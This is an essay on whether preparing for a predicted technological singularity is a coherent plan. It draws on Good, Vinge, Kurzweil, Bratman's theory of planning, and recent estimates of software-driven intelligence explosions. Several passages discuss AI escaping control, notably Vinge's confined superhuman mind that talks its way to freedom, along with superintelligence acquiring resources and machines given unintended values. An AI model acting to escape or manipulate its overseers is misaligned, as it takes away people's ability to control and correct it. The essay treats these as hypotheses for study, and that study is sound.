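# Whether preparing for a predicted technological singularity is a coherent plan

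## What is being predicted, and what would make a plan for it coherent?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history after which human affairs would change beyond what we now expect. Most people who predict it expect machines smarter than any human to cause it. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and some of them conclude that we should prepare. Preparing means acting before the event to change whether, when or how it happens, or how well people fare in it. Whether that makes sense depends on what one expects to happen, and the originators of the idea expected rather different things.

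### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The sentence, which does not mention thinking machines, is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers have often presented it as von Neumann's own words. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero.

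In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now usually means a sharp acceleration in AI progress, caused by AI systems improving AI, that fits years of advances into months or less. Good thought people would need to invent nothing after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought it would more likely than not exist before the year 2000. He was not cautious about building it, and his opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building it early.

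Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used Ulam's word "singularity" for the outcome of the mechanism Good had described. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He wrote that we must discard our models at the singularity, and that science-fiction writers had already noticed the problem because they felt an opaque wall across the future where they used to set their stories.

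In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life, and placed it in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the date. Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of a thousand dollars each, so a single year's new hardware would perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new hardware would perform a billion times the human total. Kurzweil judged that only then would the expansion of intelligence be profound enough to call a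 singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold should be the threshold when parity in the 2030s is not. The calculation also covers only hardware, so Kurzweil needed a separate argument that software would keep pace. He expected growth rates to stay finite throughout, and thought the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not merged with the technology.

### Three meanings, and what each would have us do

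By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several incompatible ideas. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The differences matter to anyone who wants to prepare.

He called Kurzweil's school *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Someone who believes the strong claim should plan around those dates. If a school system needs twelve years to educate a child, for example, its planners could use the curves to find what machines will do in the twelfth year and write the curriculum to match. Their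 main danger is starting late, which Kurzweil illustrates with a parable. Lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday, and comes home to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings multiply the cover 128-fold. If the pads double every three days, a remedy that takes three weeks to work has to begin while the lake still looks clear.

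*Event horizon* is Vinge's school. It holds that humans have always been the most intelligent beings on the planet, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything we know. Its strong claim is that nobody can forecast anything useful beyond a certain point, the prediction horizon. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, the argument goes, you must play as well as Deep Blue, so to know what a superhuman mind will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is. Whether or not this follows, the school planners' twelve-year curriculum makes no sense to someone who believes it, but that person can still influence the state in which people reach the horizon. Vinge suggested research into "intelligence amplification", meaning tools that raise human ability, such as letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments.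 People would then take part in whatever followed, without having to foresee it. He had hoped to find a clearly safer path this way and admitted that he had not.

The third school, *intelligence explosion*, is Good's and Yudkowsky's. If technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can improve the technology, which can then produce still smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out, but at 1.1 the process never dies out, and the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements. Someone who expects this has to finish the important work before this process starts, because there may be no time for corrections afterwards. For instance, a method for keeping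 a powerful machine under control would need testing on weaker machines first.

The time available to prepare depends on which feedback loop drives the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that software improvements alone can drive from one that also needs better chip designs, and from a third that needs both of these and faster chip production. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so the software explosion would probably give the least warning.

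Yudkowsky complained that people mix the schools together. Their core claims support one another, but most of their strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's curve for computer hardware to 2099 is predicting what Vinge calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress will not speed up once machines do the research. Mixing the schools is still common. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky himself wrote with Salamon and colleagues, describes the "technological singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion. This does little harm in an introduction but could do a lot in a plan, because someone who takes the date from Kurzweil and the unpredictability from Vinge is relying on two beliefs that cannot both be true.

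### Four aims

People who say "prepare" also have at least four different aims. Vinge raised two of them when he asked whether the event could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide it so as to survive.

Vinge thought that trying to prevent the singularity was hopeless. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. A delay of a few years would not prevent the singularity, but it could matter a great deal to people who have work to finish.

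*Steering* means accepting that the event will come and trying to influence its course. Good had this aim before he wrote his famous paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) considered both utopia and the extermination of the human race possible, and said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Vinge compared the people who build the technology to people who set off an avalanche, who can choose the initial conditions but may not know which nudge is the right one.

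*Adapting* means taking the event and its course as given and changing laws, institutions or habits to suit. Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs as the singularity approached. A government that redesigned its unemployment insurance to prepare for this would be adapting.

The last aim is *securing one's own position*. Kurzweil calls people "singularitarians" if they understand the singularity and have reflected on what it means for their own lives. He expects it to let people live as long as they want, so anyone who agrees has a strong reason to stay alive until then. He and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Someone who moves their savings into chip manufacturers is also trying to secure their own position, but financially.

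These aims conflict. Good, who feared extinction without the machine, would have considered delay dangerous, and a person who hopes that machines will cure ageing has a personal reason to oppose it. An investor in chip manufacturers may be financing faster development while a neighbour campaigns to slow it. The aims also differ in what counts as success. If prevention works, the singularity does not happen, and an observer may be unable to tell whether the plan succeeded or the prediction was wrong.

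### Four tests, from the philosophy of planning

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why we make plans instead of deciding each matter as it arises. Deliberation takes time, and we may have little of it when we need to act. We also need to coordinate, both with other people and with ourselves at other times. A plan can serve these purposes only if it meets certain demands, which suggest four tests of whether preparing for a singularity is a coherent plan.

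1. **The beliefs agree with one another.** Bratman requires that a person's plans be consistent among themselves and with what the person believes. He intends to fly home on Sunday evening and to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so he cannot also take the afternoon limousine to the airport.
2. **The means could serve the end.** A plan begins as a sketch, and the planner has to fill it in with steps that lead to the goal. Bratman calls a failure here means-end incoherence. He judges by the planner's own beliefs. For an event that nobody has seen it seems reasonable to ask a little more, namely that the planner can explain how the steps would bring about the result.
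3. **The timing works.** Bratman does not ask for a complete plan at once. The steps must be as full as the planner believes is required *now*. How much that is depends on lead time, the time a measure takes to become effective once someone has begun it.
4. **The planner will still follow the plan when the moment comes.** In the normal course of events, someone who plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six will at least try to take one. The plan also has to survive until six. Bratman calls this stability, and by it he means that a person does not reopen a settled question without good cause.

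A plan can also be too stable, so the fourth test needs care. Bratman holds that a person who learns that the planned action has become impossible must reconsider. Smaller surprises are harder to judge. Someone might arrive at the theatre and find that tickets are more expensive than expected. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it may be reasonable to go in anyway, even if they would have chosen a piano concert instead had they known the price. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, adds plasticity as a norm alongside stability. For a plan that may have to wait decades, the hard part is deciding in advance which news should change it.

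Philosophers have asked why anyone should care about such norms, which might be no more than mental tidiness. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, replies that being a planner is useful, and that the norms also track what it takes to govern oneself over time. The first reason is probably enough here, since people who want to prepare for a singularity want to achieve something by it. But a plan can pass all four tests while resting on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates whether an attitude fits a person's other attitudes from whether the person ought to have it. The example of the cab and the theatre also involves only one person, whereas a company or a government has many members with different beliefs, and its leaders change, which makes the first and fourth tests harder to pass.

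### A flood of unknown date

We can apply the tests to an invented case in which a woman owns a house by a river. Old records suggest a 2 percent chance of a serious flood in any year, whatever happened the year before. That makes the chance of at least one flood over thirty years about 45 percent, though nobody can say in which year it would come. She plans to raise the house on piers, keep boards that seal the doors, and put them up whenever the river gauge passes a certain mark. The last item is a conditional plan, a commitment of the form "if this sign appears, we will do that".

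Her beliefs are consistent as long as she does not also expect a flood that would sweep away the house and its piers. Boards a metre high could serve their purpose if she expects half a metre of water, but they would be useless against three metres. On timing, if the piers take three years to pay for and build, the chance that a flood comes first is about 6 percent, which she can accept. A dyke that took forty years would more likely than not come too late. So she does not need to know the date of the flood, provided it will probably not come before her measures are ready. If the boards take six weeks to arrive, she has to order them while the river is low. The fourth test is whether she will carry out the plan. After three false alarms she may leave the boards in the garage, and the plan will then fail when a flood does come.

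A river flood is easier for a homeowner to plan for than a singularity would be. She can estimate the yearly chance of a flood from past ones. Water will behave much as it did last time, so a flood board that held once will probably hold again. She also has no reason to expect that a far more capable helper will turn up halfway through and dry out the house for free.

There are three competing claims about preparing for a singularity. The first is that preparation is impossible, because if nobody can see past the prediction horizon, nobody can tell which means would serve which end. The second is that preparation is pointless, because more capable AI will later solve our current problems, or because the event may never come and the effort would be wasted. The third is that preparation is useful, because some things done beforehand would change whether or how the event happens, or who comes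 through it well. Each claim could be true of one aim and false of another. For example, a person who has no idea what the world will look like after a singularity might still have good reason to want it to happen ten years later than it otherwise would.

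## Are the forecasts good enough to plan on?

The owner of the house by the river could estimate the yearly chance of a flood from past floods. Forecasters have no record of past singularities, so they reason from a mechanism that could produce one and check it against what they know about AI research so far.

They now mostly debate an intelligence explosion driven by software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it in two steps. First, AI systems take over more and more AI research, and because a developer can run many copies at once, its effective research workforce grows. This workforce then finds better software, which makes the AI researchers cheaper to run or more capable, so the workforce grows again. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists,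 and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each day. On a set of research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens per attempt. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Because the figures are rough, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

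### What r measures

A huge workforce does not guarantee fast progress, because improvements get harder to find. Economists express the balance between research effort and this growing difficulty as a number called the returns to research effort, or r. When effort grows steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if r is 1.4 and effort grows 10 percent a year, software quality grows about 14 percent a year.

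If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, every doubling of software quality also doubles the workforce. When r is exactly 1, the larger workforce just makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is below 1, the larger workforce can't keep up with the harder problems, and each doubling takes longer. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, so progress speeds up for as long as r stays above 1. Computation has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

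The model is dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), where A is software quality and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β.

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace, at which software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

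This result rests on weak data. The 90 percent intervals around the three estimates of r run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values well below 1. The λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 23, whereas an r below 1 would remove the acceleration altogether.

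Estimates of r have errors in both directions. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who have published in a field, which is a crude proxy. Computing power grew quickly in the years they studied, and some of the gains they credit to software may have depended on it, which would make their r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions behind the debate "shakier than most people realize".

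### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a fixed amount of time.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) relies heavily on diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI systems would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

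This is true, but it does not settle the matter, because β already measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Chip makers kept progress going by hiring many more researchers. In a software explosion, the improvements would supply the extra researchers, and whether they supply enough depends on r.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long the growth would have to last. The hypothesis he attacks requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so even a small decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds, would matter a lot. His example is a famous 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. But he grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that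 takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Planners have to care about even that smaller advance, because ten years of progress in one year would upset most plans, even if it stopped far short of a singularity.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings and weather prediction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. This weakens Thorstad's chess example, but it also means that anyone who predicts that machine intelligence will double would need to say on which scale.

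The evidence on compute is even harder to interpret. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for access. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in the companies' mix of compute and staff, as compute became cheaper relative to wages, to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. The elasticity is above 1 if labour can readily replace compute and below 1 if a shortage of either holds back the other.

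Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and it gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The study does more to identify what to measure than to settle the answer, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

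A compute bottleneck might also leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the economists' argument with one plausible setting of a standard formula and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about thirty times faster. A year's progress would take about twelve days, so the limit would give a planner little reassurance.

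Tasks that resist automation set a similar ceiling. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The remaining tenth may shrink, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, gives better technology two separate effects: it gets more research out of each unit of compute, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If that share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the ceiling in Thorstad's example would rise from ten to a hundred. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

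### Fast growth without a singularity

The fourth friction, time, affects what "singularity" can mean here. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on. An endless series of these doublings would take only about 19 months and make software quality infinite. Nobody expects that, and Chan and colleagues warn that their model breaks down in the limit. Ord explains why an infinite result is hard to get even in theory.

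AI improves in steps, as researchers design a system, train it and use it to help build the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If no step can be shorter than, say, a week, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so total progress by that date is finite, however large the steps become. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. If the first step takes two years and each later step takes half as long as the one before, all the steps fit into four years. If the steps take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, they do not fit into any finite period, because the sum grows without limit.

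In practice, each new generation of models takes some minimum time to produce. The ninth doubling in the calculation by Chan and colleagues would take about two weeks, whereas training a frontier model can now take three months or more. Developers might get around this by improving one model repeatedly after training, or by fitting several doublings into one training run, but it is unclear how much this would help.

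Ord thinks the growth rate could climb as AI systems take over the research, settle at a new and much faster exponential, and finally level off, perhaps well below the limits of intelligence. If each improvement makes the next sufficiently larger, he considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but never heads for infinity. Someone can therefore reject the mathematical singularity and still expect most of what people want to prepare for.

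### How close is the threshold?

Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion but are probably approaching it. They base this on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing.

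The answer depends on three quantities: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much better software raises capability. Their product has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second has to exceed about 0.15. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A one-point gain, such as the one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

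The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the engineers only became twice as productive, the figure is about 4 percent per point.

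The threshold could be lower too. Replacing the first quantity with the r of about 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use would lower it from 15 percent to 11 percent. An r of 1.9 would lower it to 8 percent, which the reported gains already exceed. The two papers measure research effort differently, so their numbers do not combine exactly. Still, the finding that the loop cannot yet sustain itself clearly has little margin. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a note in which two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

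### Forecasts with dates

Forecasters disagree about dates, partly because they are forecasting different events. Whitfill and Wu cite *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence emerges in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues report two other forecasts, one by Jack Clark of Anthropic and one from a pilot study that METR published. The study asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on other questions, about effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency).

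| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superintelligence, reached by AI systems improving AI | 2027 |
| METR's pilot study, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as before | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (medians) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system that could build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
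| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes AI research projects that take human experts months | Mid-2028, if the trend since 2024 continues |

Clark's 60 percent and the superforecasters' 8 percent could both be reasonable because they are forecasts of different events. An AI system might be able to build its successor in 2028 while a shortage of chips keeps progress at its old pace. Good treated automation and acceleration as one event, but Cunningham and colleagues separate them because full automation leads to acceleration only if the feedback is strong enough. Clark also works for a company that is trying to automate its own research, so he knows more than most outsiders about the state of the work and has more reason to believe it will succeed.

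Surveys of AI researchers have given later dates. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. The survey is too old to use as a current forecast, but it shows that only ten years ago, AI researchers commonly gave dates in the second half of the century.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how likely researchers think a technological explosion would be once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whenever that happens. The argument for an explosion is that AI would do nearly all research, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer gave this argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being right, as in two earlier surveys since 2016.

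### The record of earlier predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of old forecasts, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Most often, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. Expertise in building AI did not seem to help people predict when it would arrive.

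Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancy and found that the dates did not cluster just before their expected deaths. A planner therefore cannot correct a forecast by adjusting for the forecaster's age. The finding is evidence against a popular explanation, that people predict what they hope to live to see. The writer Kevin Kelly called the supposed pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after a computer scientist and a journalist who had noticed it.

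*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) opens with Vinge's 1993 prediction that "within thirty years" we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. We did not have them by 2023, though his wider window runs to 2030. Good's date of 2000 has also passed. These misses are a reason to distrust precise dates, but they are weak evidence about whether the event is near now, since a forecast of "15 to 25 years" made in 2010 would mean 2025 to 2035.

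Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they expected about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. They had not expected a score that high until 2025.

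According to Chan and colleagues, the length of task that AI systems can complete used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Over two years, the old rate would give an elevenfold increase and the new one about 250-fold. Anyone who planned at the start of 2024 by extending the old trend would have prepared much too late.

The work itself has changed as quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began using chatbots for short snippets. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure AI's share of the progress.

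### Has it already begun?

In 2026 Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, each said that the singularity had begun. If they mean that technological change is speeding up, few people would disagree. If they mean a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, the measurements so far count against that claim. Jakub Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, is one of the signers of the statement that productivity gains have not reached the threshold. If they mean that the world has passed Vinge's prediction horizon, they should no longer be able to make useful forecasts, yet both run companies whose investments depend on their forecasts for the next few years.

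Taken literally, the announcement would make it too late to prepare only if the singularity is a single moment. If it is a process like the one Ord describes, with growth rates that climb for a while and then level off, people could still complete measures with short lead times after it had started.

The announcement is also useless as a trigger for a conditional plan, because Musk and Altman have given no threshold to watch for. The homeowner and her neighbours can all read the river gauge. A productivity gain of 15 percent per index point is a crude threshold, but if AI companies published the data, other people could check whether progress had passed it.

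For now a planner has to work with a spread of dates, and both the early and the late ones deserve real weight. The superforecasters' 8 percent by 2029 is close to the chance of a flood at the house over four years, which the owner thought worth preparing for. Their event is only a tripling in the growth of effective compute, and Clark and the AI Futures Project expect more than that, sooner. But the superforecasters' figures also imply a 92 percent chance that no such acceleration happens by 2029. If r is below 1, or experiments have to grow with the largest models, software alone may never produce an explosion, and one that depends on new chips and power plants will take longer.

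## If nothing can be foreseen beyond the event, is preparation impossible?

Suppose the forecasters settled their differences and agreed on 2031. A planner would still need to know what the preparations would achieve, and if Vinge is right about the prediction horizon, nobody can know that. The argument has four steps:

1. The singularity is by definition an event beyond which nobody can predict anything.
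2. A coherent plan needs some reason to think that its steps will bring about its end.
3. The ends people have in mind when they prepare for a singularity lie beyond the event.
4. So nobody has reason to think that any preparation will bring about its end, and no plan to prepare is coherent.

Step 2 is Bratman's means-end test, which is a weak requirement. Step 3 is false of people who only want to delay the event, but for most other aims, whether the argument succeeds depends on step 1.

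### How much is supposed to be unpredictable?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea, which he published with Vinge's reply as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found three separate claims in Vinge's essay: that progress would become extremely fast, that there would be superhuman intelligence, and that nobody could predict what followed. He asked what we should say if the first two came true and the third did not. We could choose whether to call that a singularity, but our choice wouldn't change how much anyone could foresee. Step 1 therefore needs evidence and can't rest on a definition.

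Bostrom also wrote that if the third claim is true, and we cannot obtain knowledge of the world after the singularity, then we have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we cannot anticipate how our present actions would affect that world. He thought the claim should therefore be examined carefully, and that it was unfortunate that people had built it into the definition of the singularity.

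The claim has at least three versions. The strongest is that we can foresee nothing at all beyond the event. A weaker version is that we can't foresee the details, though we may foresee some general features. A third is that foresight works as usual until the event and fails afterwards. Only the strongest version supports the conclusion that no preparation for what follows the event could make sense.

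It is hard to find anyone who consistently holds that nothing can be foreseen beyond the singularity. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He was predicting what a mind beyond the singularity would achieve, without knowing what its advice would be.

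When his critics pressed him, Vinge proposed a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this version was still very credible. His intuition continued to favour the strong claim, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. Hanson wrote in his reply, *Singularity* (1998), that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". So by 1998 Vinge had largely given up step 1 as a statement of fact, although many people who cite him have not.

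### Predicting the winner without the moves

The usual argument for the strongest version is that only a player as good as Deep Blue could predict its moves. Yudkowsky answers it in *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, or of an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess whatever move looks best to him, so his guesses would be the same for both players, but he still expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but she can predict that they will reach the airport.

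*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the same problem, makes the point more precisely. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea, you can give each of them 5 percent. Suppose also that a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities you wrote down. You have the same expectations about each machine's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a strange move, you suspect the move has a strength you missed, whereas a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your beliefs about the result therefore include more than your beliefs about each move, so you may be able to predict the result even when you can't predict the moves.

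In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that we cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a system smarter than us will take, even if we know its goals. Even if he is right, we might still be able to predict the outcome of those actions.

However, the chess example works only because we know what Kasparov wants. If the visitor doesn't know where the driver wants to go, she can infer from his skill only that they will get there. A planner who expects a superintelligence but has no idea of its goals is in the same position. Even then, the planner can perhaps predict a little. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that if we found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any goal takes energy and materials, so we might expect a superintelligence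 to acquire them. That would be a reason to worry, but it wouldn't help much in deciding what to do.

Bostrom replied in 1998 that we may come to know the goals of superintelligent machines because people will choose them. We will make the machines, or may even be them, so we should be able to influence what they value. With advanced technology, they could then reshape the world to fit those values. He suggested that the future might contain a small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when they build the first superintelligence. Once on a track, events would move towards the state of the world that best satisfied those values. He added that if several independent agents were competing, we should be able to predict some of their behaviour using economics.

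This reply depends on a condition Bostrom stated openly, that the builders don't make a serious mistake and create a machine with values they did not intend. Much of the later worry about AI is that they will. But planners can help meet this condition. The visitor doesn't have to deduce an unknown driver's destination if she can choose the driver and tell him where to go. Research that helped developers give a machine the goals they intend would make what follows the singularity both better and more predictable, which would give planners some of the foresight they need.

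Adapting to the world after the singularity has no such advantage. Bostrom conceded that even if we knew which value would dominate, we might be unable to work out what that world would look like. Nobody knows, for instance, how to arrange matter to produce the most pleasure. A government writing unemployment rules for that world would need to know whether jobs, employers or money still existed, and it couldn't work that out just from knowing that the machines will achieve their goals.

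Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the open discussion, suggested a more modest kind of foresight, pointing out that simpler creatures predict the parts of human behaviour they care about (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A dog learns when its owner comes home and which drawer holds the food without knowing what an office is. People might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter most to them. But the dog learned from hundreds of ordinary days, and it would not have predicted its first visit to the vet. Before the event, people would have no similar experience of superhuman behaviour to learn from.

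### If foresight fails only afterwards

If prediction fails only from the singularity onward, a planner can still forecast the approach to it, as Vinge did in some detail. He imagined two countries with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever finished first would win permanently. Each side spies on the other with ever better technology, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take very big risks. He thought this might lead to extinction. His forecast depends on how frightened governments behave, for which there is a great deal of evidence, and doesn't require knowing what a superhuman mind would think.

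The period leading up to the singularity matters partly for its own sake, so a sceptic would not be quite right to object that it matters only because of what comes afterwards, which we can't foresee. Everyone who dies in a war during that period loses something we already understand. Survival is also a precondition of anything good that might happen to people later. A planner can try to secure that precondition without knowing what the good will be, just as parents may teach a child to read without knowing which books the child will want.

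Preconditions give a planner only limited guidance, though. Vinge mentioned worse possibilities than extinction, such as a world in which human-like minds are kept as components of larger machines. If those are likely enough, reaching the horizon alive no longer clearly counts as success. The planner therefore needs at least a rough belief about what lies beyond the horizon, namely that it is worth reaching.

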